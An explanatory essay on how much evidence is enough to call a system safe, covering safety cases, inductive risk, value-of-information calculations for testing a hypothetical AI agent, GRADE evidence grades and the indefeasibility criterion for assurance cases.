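# How much evidence is enough to call a system safe, and when further testing could change the verdict

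## What a safety verdict rests on

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system's risks are low enough for people to use it. Aviation, nuclear power and the railways have practised it for decades, and developers of advanced AI systems have recently begun to borrow its methods. In every field, someone has to decide whether a system goes into service without having all the possible evidence, because tests leave out some conditions and there is always another test to run. A standard of evidence is a rule for when the evidence is good enough to act on. Some standards require only the best evidence that current methods can produce, while the most demanding require that nothing anyone could credibly learn would change the decision.

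### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim can be checked only if it specifies the system, how the system is used, the harm being considered, and the level that the risk of that harm stays below.

The name of the system has to include its version, because evidence about last month's system may not hold for this month's. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for companies that supply military equipment, requires contractors to record the exact configuration of what they deliver and to review the safety argument when they change that configuration. It defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", so a safe system may still carry some risk. Even when a risk is tolerable, British practice is to keep reducing it until a further reduction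 would cost grossly more than it was worth.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety claim for a hypothetical AI model with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer claims that the probability of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. If better prompting, better software around the model or further training improves the model beyond a stated margin, the claim expires and the developer has to make the case again.

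*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties its claim to a "deployment window", a fixed period after which someone must reassess the system, and gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe within it. If the window is a year, that is ten thousand times more permissive than the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for disasters of roughly similar size. Both numbers are only illustrations, but the gap is a fair indication of how little people agree on what level of risk is tolerable, which no amount of testing will settle.

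### Evidence, safety case, verdict

A verdict on a safety claim is the decision to deploy the system or hold it back. Evidence is the information available to the decision-maker, such as test results, analyses of the design and records from earlier use. Two people can agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts because one tolerates more risk.

In many industries, a safety case connects the evidence to the claim that a system is safe. The Ministry of Defence defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. Good test reports alone do not meet this definition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false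 statement, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For instance, a developer might claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and offer as evidence that it failed a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The developer must then explain why failing those tasks implies being unable to help with a weapon, and this step is often the weakest.

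In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe the practice, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. The British standard also requires contractors to use engineering methods that can find "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim.

The standard also separates the contractor who writes the safety case from the person who gives the verdict. Only an "accountable person", someone with authority to make executive decisions about safety, may judge that a risk is tolerable. The safety case supports that judgement. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar division for AI, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides.

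### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can err by deploying an unsafe system or by holding back a safe one. Deploying an unsafe system can cause harm, while holding back a safe one forgoes the good it would have done in the meantime and adds the expense of the delay. The losses from delay are easier to overlook because nobody can point to the victims, but people who design safety tests do worry about them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations built on overly conservative assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

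With a given test, reducing false alarms means missing more real harm, and vice versa. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows this with experiments on dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists dose rats for two years and count tumours. If they require a very large difference between dosed and undosed rats before calling it real, they will raise few false alarms but miss some real harm, and regulators will be too lax. If they accept a small difference, regulators will be too strict. A larger experiment would reduce both errors, but a study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

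The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot determine how much evidence is enough. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We should want far more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

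A little arithmetic makes the argument precise. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *L* the loss from deploying it if it is, and *D* the loss from holding it back if it is safe. Deploying has an expected cost of *pL*, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Deploying is the cheaper choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) < *D* / *L*.

If deploying an unsafe system is as bad as withholding a safe one, a system is safe enough to deploy when its chance of being unsafe is below 50%. If deploying an unsafe system is 99 times worse, that chance must be below 1%, and if it is 9,999 times worse, below 0.01%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to set how much evidence a test must provide when it finds no harmful behaviour. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of more than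 99 to get below 1%, while someone already fairly confident that the system is safe needs less.

The formula is crude because it assumes that both losses can be quantified, which is doubtful for the worst harms. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the same principle without figures, arguing that the evidence for a safety claim should become more stringent as the possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but Navaie does not think such a target makes sense yet for AI, which has no comparable accident records and poorly defined failure modes.

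### Should testers report a probability and stop there?

Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that it is not the scientist's job to accept or reject hypotheses at all. A physician might want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus before inoculating children, and a veterinarian before inoculating pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis will serve either the physician or the veterinarian badly. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead give them the probability and let each decide.

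Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

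A critic of Jeffrey might call Douglas's objection more practical, and I think the facts of laboratory work make it harder to escape. Researchers make choices that risk error long before they have a probability to report. Three sets of pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from one dioxin study, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven experts had to settle the classification by majority vote. Calling every borderline case harmless rather than cancerous makes dioxin look safer. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because high doses left other damage visible on the slides.

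AI testing has its own borderline cases. Kaur points out that the measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule. Given the same model and prompts, a strict judge who flags doubtful outputs will find a higher rate than a lenient one. A defender of Jeffrey could answer that testers should publish both counts, which would help when there are two or three such choices but less when there are hundreds. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's version of the argument, but concludes that policy advisers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements.

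The dispute is narrower for safety claims than it was for science in general. A safety claim already specifies a use, so Jeffrey's children and monkeys are the subjects of two different claims, each with its own tolerable level of risk. The British rule that contractors assess and an accountable person decides also keeps his division of labour. Douglas adds that the accountable person needs to know how the testers treated the doubtful cases, because those choices affect the number they report.

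### How probable, and how likely to move

Even if the testers report a probability, we can still ask how much it would change if they learned more.

Suppose you toss one coin ten times and get five heads, and another ten thousand times and get five thousand. The natural estimate of the chance of heads is 50% for both. If you bet on a coin only when its estimated chance of heads is at least 45%, both coins pass. But if ten more tosses of the first coin give only three heads, its estimate falls to eight in twenty, or 40%, and it no longer passes. A fair coin gives three heads or fewer in ten tosses about one time in six. Ten more tosses could not make the second coin fail, because that would take more than 1,100 tails in a row.

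The usual word for this resistance to new information is resilience. The two coins have the same probability but very different resilience. If you have to bet now, only the probability matters, but if you can toss again first, you can use resilience to judge whether another toss is worth the trouble. Similarly, a 1% chance that a system is unsafe might be a rough guess after a week's work or the settled result of years of trials, and the case for further testing is much stronger when it is a rough guess.

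A verdict is resilient if new evidence is unlikely to change it, and this can be true of a verdict that a system is unsafe. If a system has failed in a third of ten thousand trials, that verdict is highly resilient, and there is no point in testing the same version further. Resilience also depends on the kind of new evidence. After ten thousand tosses of a coin, a few more will barely change the estimated chance of heads on a bet, but learning that somebody will swap the coin before the bet could change it a lot.

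### A million tasks a day

Suppose a developer wants to deploy an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's databases. The agent would perform one million tasks a day. So far it has completed 10,000 test tasks without a severe failure, meaning an action that does serious, irreversible damage. Should the developer deploy it?

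Ten thousand tasks is 1% of the agent's planned daily work. If the agent failed severely once in 100,000 tasks, the tests would probably have found no severe failures, but the deployed agent would cause about ten a day. If one severe failure a year were tolerable, the agent could fail severely no more than once in 365 million tasks. The developer also has to specify the agent's version, its tools and permissions, and who may give it work. If the agent could only read files during testing, a clean result is poor evidence that it will be safe when it can delete them.

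A car's electronic brake controller, by comparison, receives a handful of measurements, such as pedal pressure and the speed of each wheel, each within a known range, and sends out a command for brake pressure. Road conditions vary endlessly, but they affect the controller only through those measurements. Its designers specified in advance how it should respond to them. In classical safety engineering, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the same inputs produce the same outputs, and engineers can work systematically through the ways components fail.

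The agent's behaviour is open-ended, meaning nobody can list its possible inputs, tasks and outcomes in advance. A task may be any request a user can put into words, and each web page or file the agent opens is a further input. Its developer trained it on large amounts of data instead of programming it line by line, and learns what it can do by testing it. Lee and colleagues add that its behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt, further training and the software around it. They acknowledge that older safety cases already dealt with probabilistic risks and human operators, so the contrast with traditional engineering is only partial.

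Engineers can spread the braking controller's tests across the known ranges and work out which combinations they haven't tried, but they have no complete list to compare the agent's 10,000 tasks with. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for general-purpose systems. Recognising a failure also takes more judgement. The Ministry of Defence notes that autonomous systems may by design behave in ways nobody expected, and asks contractors to analyse each surprise to establish whether it is part of the design or evidence against the claim that the system is safe.

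## The standards, from the best available evidence to a verdict no test could overturn

Lawyers, doctors, economists and philosophers have all had to work out when evidence is good enough to act on, and five standards cover most of their answers. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are the best available evidence, a degree of support fixed in advance, evidence so good that no further test is worth its cost, evidence that further research is very unlikely to overturn, and a verdict that no possible investigation would overturn. The order is rough because the third standard may let someone stop early when tests are expensive.

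### The best evidence available

Many laws require keeping up with the "state of the art". The EU's 2016 data protection law, for example, requires companies to consider it, along with cost, when they decide how to secure personal data. This duty grows as methods improve, even if the law isn't amended.

EU product liability law contains the same idea in the form of a defence. Under the new directive (Council of the European Union, 2024), manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This development-risk defence already existed under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces on 9 December 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Revision of Directive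 85/374/EEC on liability for defective products*.

Manufacturers are held to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", whatever they themselves knew. In a 1997 case about the older directive, Advocate General Tesauro, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, explained "accessible" with an imaginary researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese, in a journal that never leaves the region. He said a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of the discovery.

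The best argument for this standard is that nobody can do better than the best current methods. If regulators insist on evidence that no one knows how to produce, they will either ban the technology in effect or receive documents that only appear to contain that evidence. Medicine also relies on imperfect evidence. Navaie points out that randomised trials can't cover every kind of patient, yet rules about trial evidence still make claims about treatments more reliable and easier to contest.

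Where the science is weak, the best available evidence may be nearly worthless. *Development risks defence in the digital age* (2024) traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in babies exposed to it during pregnancy, and asks whether lawmakers should keep the defence now that AI is entering ordinary products. Requiring developers to use only the tests that exist also creates a bad incentive, because the field that invests least in testing then has the easiest standard to meet.

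Defenders of the standard can reply by adding a minimum that does not depend on the state of the science, as the directive does. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The limits of scientific knowledge matter only afterwards, as a defence against liability. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Member states may also withdraw the defence for particular types of product when the public interest justifies it.

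An English court found a further limit to the defence in 2001, in *A v National Blood Authority*. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when no test could identify the infected bags of blood. But doctors knew that some bags were infected, and the judge held that the defence covers only risks that nobody knows about. The case concerned the older directive and does not bind courts in the EU. By the same reasoning, though, a developer who knows that models like its own sometimes misbehave could not plead that it had no way to tell when.

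### A degree of support fixed in advance

A minimum of this kind is a step towards a threshold standard, in which people fix the required degree of support before they look at the evidence, as courts do. In England, a civil claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that judges decline to express as a percentage.

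Lawmakers sometimes lower the standard of proof. The Council of the European Union text notes that national courts often require "a high degree of probability" from people who claim that a product injured them. Some claimants would have little hope of meeting that standard, for instance if they had to explain the inner workings of an AI system. When a court finds the difficulty excessive, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage, and the manufacturer may still contest the point. The stated reason is that manufacturers know far more about their products than injured people do.

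Aviation regulators require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that it is not anticipated during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, puts that lifetime at 100 million to a billion flights. He suggests that "not anticipated" might mean being at least 90% confident that the software contains no faults. If regulators approved ten types of aircraft at exactly 90%, they should expect one of them to have faulty software. They would therefore also need grounds for thinking that any faults would rarely cause a failure.

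The usual standard in statistics is 95% confidence, which describes how often a method gives the right answer over many uses. People often misread it as the probability that a particular conclusion is true.

A threshold is useful because outsiders can check whether it has been met, and a developer who has announced one can't quietly lower it after disappointing results. Critics are right that figures like 95% are arbitrary when they come from custom, but a decision-maker can instead derive a threshold by weighing the losses from deploying against those from holding back, as in the formula for that choice.

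A harder objection is that a claim can pass a threshold on almost no evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are at a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and there are no tickets or witnesses. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, which is "more likely than not", so the organiser ought to win. The same argument applies to every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

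Most people feel the court should dismiss the case, because none of the evidence is about this spectator in particular. One reply is to keep the threshold and require the parties to bring whatever further evidence they could reasonably get. A safety threshold could have a similar condition, such as a minimum number of tests, but then someone has to decide how many tests are enough.

### When another test is worth its cost

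In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to decide whether to run a test. Before running it, the decision-maker lists the possible results and what they would do after each, then compares how well they would do on average with the test and without it. The difference is the value of the information. If it exceeds the cost of the test, they run the test. Otherwise, they decide without it.

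The economist Karl Claxton brought the method to health care in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). Health services often refused to adopt a new treatment until its advantage was statistically significant. Claxton argued that they should choose the treatment with the higher expected net benefit even if the difference wasn't significant, because patients miss benefits while health services wait for significance. Whether to pay for more research is a separate decision that depends on how likely the research is to change the choice of treatment and how much would be at stake if it did. British researchers have since used the method to help set priorities for publicly funded trials.

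Suppose the AI agent that a developer hopes will carry out a million tasks a day has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous. In arbitrary units, deploying it is worth +10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, and holding it back is worth 0. A test catches a dangerous agent 80% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5% of the time. Repeated tests are independent given whether the agent is safe or dangerous, so these rates apply to each test regardless of earlier results.

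Deploying without a test has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 9 − 20 = −11.

Holding back is worth 0, so the verdict is to hold back. Deploying is better only when the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

Now add one test. The chance that the agent is safe and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the developer deploys after a pass and holds back after a fail, the expected value is

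0.855 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 8.55 − 4 = 4.55.

Without the test the developer would have held back and got 0, so the test is worth 4.55.

If the agent passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.02 / 0.875, or 2.29%, and the verdict changes to deploy. A second test is now useful only because it might stop the deployment. It has a 0.0229 × 0.8 = 0.0183 chance of catching a dangerous agent and saving 200, an average gain of 3.66. It has a 0.9771 × 0.05 = 0.0489 chance of blocking a safe agent and forgoing 10, an average loss of 0.49. The test is therefore worth 3.66 − 0.49 = 3.17.

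After two passes, the chance that the system is dangerous is 0.49%. Calculated the same way as before, a third test saves 0.78 and loses 0.50, for a net value of 0.29 using unrounded figures. After three passes, the chance of danger is 0.10%. Acting on a fourth test would save only 0.17 and still lose 0.50, so the developer would do better to deploy even if the system failed. The fourth test is therefore worth nothing, because its result wouldn't change the decision.

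| Passes so far | Chance agent is dangerous | Best verdict now | Chance of danger if the next test fails | Value of the next test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Hold | 64% | 4.55 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 2.29% | Deploy | 27% | 3.17 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 0.49% | Deploy | 7.3% | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.10% | Deploy | 1.6% | 0 | 0.21 |

The last column gives the value of a test that always gives the right result. No real test can be worth more, so testing should stop once this value falls below the cost of a test. If every test costs 1 unit, the developer should stop after two passes, because even a perfect test would then be worth only 0.98.

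The first row also illustrates the warning about 95% confidence. A safe agent fails the test only 5% of the time, so a fail could be called statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But an agent that fails its first test has a 64% chance of being dangerous, not 95%, because most agents of this kind are safe and some safe agents fail by chance.

The main objection to this standard is that someone has to make up the numbers, and the answer can be very sensitive to them. If the initial chance of danger is 0.2 instead of 0.1, deploying after one pass has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = −0.4, so the developer wouldn't deploy even after a pass. The first test, which was worth 4.55, is now worth 0. A developer who wanted to skip it could get that result by claiming a higher initial chance of danger. The usual reply is to repeat the calculation over a range of plausible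 inputs and focus on the ones that change the decision. Here that would also show that two tests are worth 5.62 at the higher starting probability, which is a strong reason not to skip them.

The assumption that the two tests are independent is also questionable. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, it would be worth 0 instead of 3.17. Real tests of the same agent probably fall in between.

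### Evidence that further research is unlikely to upset

Doctors who write treatment guidelines rarely have agreed figures for every gain and loss, and they need to know how far to trust the existing research when more studies may still come. The GRADE Working Group (2004), in *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations*, proposed a common scale to replace a confusing collection of older ones. It rated evidence as high quality when "further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate of effect." With moderate evidence, further research is likely to have an important impact on that confidence and may change the estimate. Both are more likely with low-quality evidence, and at the lowest grade any estimate is very uncertain.

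Reviewers initially grade evidence from randomised trials as high and evidence from observational studies as low. They lower the grade if the studies have serious flaws, disagree without explanation, contain too little data or measure something other than what matters to patients. They can raise it if the effect is very large. For example, one set of British records showed 58 fatal poisonings per 100,000 people per year of treatment with an older class of antidepressants, compared with one for a newer class. Reviewers graded that evidence as moderate, although it was observational, came from a single source and had serious limitations.

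The best argument for waiting for stable evidence is that reversals do harm. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against coronary heart disease. Randomised trials later found no protection, and even an increased risk.

GRADE has since changed its wording. In 2011 Balshem, Helfand and colleagues described quality as confidence that the estimates are adequate to support a particular recommendation. The top grade now means being very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, a wording reproduced in *Screening for periodontal diseases by non-dental health professionals*, a plan for a dental review. The new wording avoids a fault in the old one, which made the quality of existing evidence depend on a forecast about future research. If a disease is so rare that nobody will ever run a proper trial, the little evidence that exists may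 stand unchanged for decades even if it is poor.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* gives the current definition, which is the certainty that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". This is closer to a threshold standard than to the original idea, but some medical guidance still includes stability as a secondary criterion. *Grading the Strength of a Body of Evidence*, written by Berkman, Lohr and colleagues in 2013 for reviews commissioned by a US government agency, defines a high grade mainly by closeness to the true effect, but also by the belief that "another study would not change the conclusions".

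In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested whether reviewers can tell which findings will last. They took 37 published reviews, arranged the studies by date, and cut the record off at various points to make 160 bodies of evidence. Professional reviewers graded each one without the later studies, and the researchers then checked whether the estimate held up as those studies were added.

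In a survey, 208 experts expected at least 86% of highly graded estimates to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. The experts expected no more than a third of the lowest-graded estimates to remain stable, but over half did, even on the strictest definition. The grades were not much better than chance at predicting which estimates would change.

But there were only 17 highly graded cases. Gartlehner and colleagues had also started from reviews that eventually contained highly graded evidence, which may explain why so many of the weak early estimates held up. A later study of 150 updated reviews, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), found stronger support for the top grade. Of 29 high-certainty results, 27 kept the same direction and statistical significance after the update. The lower grades did little to separate stable results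 from unstable ones, with 76% of moderate, 65% of low and 75% of very low results unchanged on the same measure. Together, the two studies suggest that reviewers can identify some of the most stable evidence, but that a middling grade is a poor guide to whether more research will change the result.

A deeper objection is that a finding can be stable and wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues measured stability because they could rarely observe a treatment's true effect, so they would have counted an estimate as a success even if every study had got it wrong in the same way. More observational studies of hormone therapy might have agreed with the earlier ones. The best reply is that further research has to include different kinds of study, with different weaknesses. The trials of hormone therapy were informative because they removed a source of error that the observational studies shared.

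The economist John Maynard Keynes had already distinguished the amount of relevant evidence, which he called "weight", from the probability it supports in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). A new piece of relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight. The rodeo organiser's evidence lacked weight in this sense. In the earlier example of two coins, ten thousand tosses carry more weight than ten, although both coins gave heads half the time.

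More weight usually brings more stability, but not always. If an agent with a long clean record does something bizarre, the evidence gains weight, yet its testers may be much less sure what the next test will show. Keynes could find no clear principle for how much weight people should gather before they act. The statistician I. J. Good gave a partial answer in 1967, when he proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the decision-maker uses it properly. When evidence takes money or time to gather, people still have to judge whether it is worth it.

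### What no investigation could overturn

The most demanding standard comes from philosophers' attempts to define truth. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher of the late nineteenth century, defined a true statement as one that agrees with the "ideal limit" towards which endless investigation would carry belief. Rushby cites a modern paraphrase in which the truth is whatever no amount of inquiry would overturn. Bertrand Russell complained that Peirce had confused what is true with how people find it out.

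Crispin Wright developed a related idea in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A statement is "superassertible" if people have, or could get, a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any addition to their information. Someone could find such a justification in the ordinary course of work, without inquiry ever having to reach an end.

For a safety claim, the strictest standard would require evidence that no test, accident report or theoretical discovery could outweigh. The closest real cases are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line and no experiment remains to be done. But a proof about software applies to a description of the software, and we still need ordinary evidence that the description fits the machine and the world around it.

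The argument for requiring a verdict that no possible investigation would overturn is that a system can meet all the other standards by luck. An agent may pass every test worth running, and the findings may look stable, while it still has a fault where nobody thought to look. The extreme standard rules this out, because an investigation that found the fault would overturn the verdict.

Nobody can certify that a verdict meets the standard that no test could overturn it, because they would have to know the results of investigations that nobody has carried out, including ones nobody has yet imagined. The standard can still serve as an ideal, since people can know when they have fallen short of it. A single credible finding against a verdict shows that it could be overturned, so reviewers can at least search for one. Some safety engineers use a softer version, called indefeasibility, which requires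 only that nobody can imagine any information that would change the verdict.

### Could further testing change the verdict?

When people say that further testing could not change a verdict, they usually have particular tests in mind. After three passes, one more test of the developer's kind could not stop the deployment, because even a fail would raise the chance of danger only to 1.6%, below the 4.8% at which deploying stops being the better choice. Two more tests could stop it, because two fails in a row would raise the chance to 21%.

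The chance that the agent is dangerous and fails both tests is 0.00104 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00066, and the chance that it is safe and fails both is 0.99896 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00250. Holding the agent back after two fails avoids an expected loss of 0.00066 × 200 = 0.133 and gives up an expected benefit of 0.00250 × 10 = 0.025, so the pair of tests is worth about 0.11, although the fourth test alone was worth 0. The developer can get the same benefit with fewer tests on average by running the fifth only if the fourth fails, which will happen about one time in twenty. If tests were cheap, a developer who looked only one test ahead would have stopped too early.

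A verdict can also stay the same because the tests are weak. Suppose the agent has the original 10% chance of being dangerous, and the only test catches just 30% of dangerous agents while failing 5% of safe ones. Deploying only if the agent passes has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.7 × 200 = 8.55 − 14 = −5.45. The developer should hold back whether the agent passes or fails, so the test is worth 0.

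The best-available standard can go badly wrong here. The weak test may be the best that anyone has, but an agent that passes it still has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous. By this standard the evidence is sufficient for a decision, because there is nothing better to wait for, but the right decision is to hold. That decision also depends on the set of tests. Three independent passes of the weak test would lower the chance of danger to 4.3%, just low enough to deploy, and a batch of three is worth about 0.86.

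Finally, the judge may be closed-minded. If the head of the company puts the chance that the agent is dangerous at exactly zero, no number of failed tests will raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would hold back only after four failed tests in a row.

The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to justify refusing to reconsider a verdict of safety. Suppose you know that the agent is safe. Then any evidence that it is dangerous must be misleading, because it supports a false conclusion. You shouldn't let misleading evidence change your mind, so you may decide now to ignore all future evidence that the agent is dangerous. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something ignore all future evidence against it. Philosophers call this the dogmatism puzzle.

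Gilbert Harman answered in *Thought* (1973) that knowledge can be lost. You may know today that the agent is safe, but if it deletes a customer's records tomorrow, you no longer know that, so you lose your premise for ignoring the evidence. Most philosophers accept something like this. It still allows sensible people to discount a single odd result when they have plenty of contrary evidence, as the developer does after three passes.

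Medical reviewers face a milder form of the same problem. Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, criticise GRADE's original wording for not specifying whose confidence further research would leave unchanged. That confidence depends partly on what a person believed before seeing the evidence. A doctor who understands how a drug works and has used similar ones for years may be sure of it after one observational study, which GRADE would grade low. Another doctor, who has no idea why the drug should work, may still have doubts after a large randomised trial, which GRADE would grade high.

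Two checks help to find out why a verdict won't change. One is to ask what a perfect test would be worth. When only the weak test is available, it would be worth 9, so the verdict is far from settled and better tests are badly needed. After three passes of the stronger test, it would be worth 0.21. By the closed-minded judge's own estimate, it would be worth nothing. The other check is to ask what the verdict would have been without the evidence. The developer who deploys after three passes would have held back without them, while the closed-minded judge would have deployed before the first test.

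### More confidence, same verdict

The fourth test is informative. If the agent passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 0.10% to 0.02%, and if it fails, the chance rises to 1.6%. The developer still deploys the agent in both cases.

GRADE originally defined high-quality evidence in terms of changes in confidence, which can happen without any change in what doctors should do. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes* followed a group of systematic reviews on pregnancy and childbirth that researchers had updated with new trials. The numbers changed in 54 of them. In five, the estimated risk moved from one side of "no difference" to the other, but stayed so close to it that the findings on statistical significance did not change. Large changes in the numbers led to different conclusions in only two.

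Extra confidence may still matter for another decision. Suppose the developer later wants to give the same agent control of a system where a dangerous agent would cause a loss of 40,000 instead of 200, and suppose the earlier tests are just as informative about that use. To justify this, the chance that the agent is dangerous would have to be below 0.025%. Three passes are not enough, but a fourth would bring the chance down to 0.022%. The fourth test is worth about 1.20 for this decision, although it was worth nothing for the original one.

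## Structured argument and the search for overlooked doubts

A safety case is meant to justify the belief that a system is safe, and philosophers have long debated when a belief is justified well enough to count as knowledge. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, took the idea of indefeasibility from that debate and proposed it as the standard for safety cases.

### From a stopped clock to a safety case

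According to a definition that goes back to Plato, you know something if it is true, you believe it, and your belief is justified. Bertrand Russell described a case that challenges this definition. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Reading a clock is normally a good way to justify a belief about the time, yet most people would deny that Alice knows the time. Edmund Gettier published two cases with the same pattern in 1963, and few philosophers have accepted the definition since.

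Rushby suggests that engineers would probably blame Alice's justification, because she never considered that the clock might be faulty. Many philosophers agree, and one of their repairs is to require a justification with no defeaters. A defeater is a claim, such as "This clock has stopped", that would make Alice's belief unjustified if she accepted it.

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson discussed a harder case in 1969. You see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book, and you conclude that Tom stole it. Unknown to you, Tom's mother says he is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement is a defeater, because if you heard it, you would no longer be justified in blaming Tom. But she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book, so her dementia defeats the defeater. The definition therefore has to require that every defeater is itself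 defeated. It is hard to say where the checking should end, because any fact that defeats a defeater might have a defeater of its own.

Rushby differs from the philosophers here because they want to define knowledge, which requires truth, and only an omniscient being could be sure of having the truth. Engineers can at best have well-justified beliefs. He therefore calls a safety case indefeasible when there is no new information that would make us withdraw our belief in it, "or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any". A review team can meet this condition on a particular day, whereas Peirce's inquiry never ends.

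The second wording is much weaker than the first, because people may fail to imagine information that would overturn a verdict even when such information exists. Alice meets the weaker condition if it has never occurred to her that clocks can stop. The condition is only as good as the search for doubts behind it, so Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer at City St George's, University of London, developed a method for organising that search. They introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020).

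### Building the argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on part of a hypothetical safety case for an AI model that criminals might misuse for cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. They divided this into three smaller claims: that monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within another five, and that staff take the model offline within one day of finding that the case no longer holds.

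One, five and one days add up to seven, but the three claims don't guarantee that total, because staff might lose time between stages. Barrett and colleagues therefore add that each stage follows the last without delay. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an addition a side-claim. It makes the argument deductively valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all four claims are true. Many safety cases accept reasons that strongly suggest the conclusion without guaranteeing it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow this during development but want the finished argument to be deductive, because a gap between the reasons and the conclusion may hide a safety flaw. For example, showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe.

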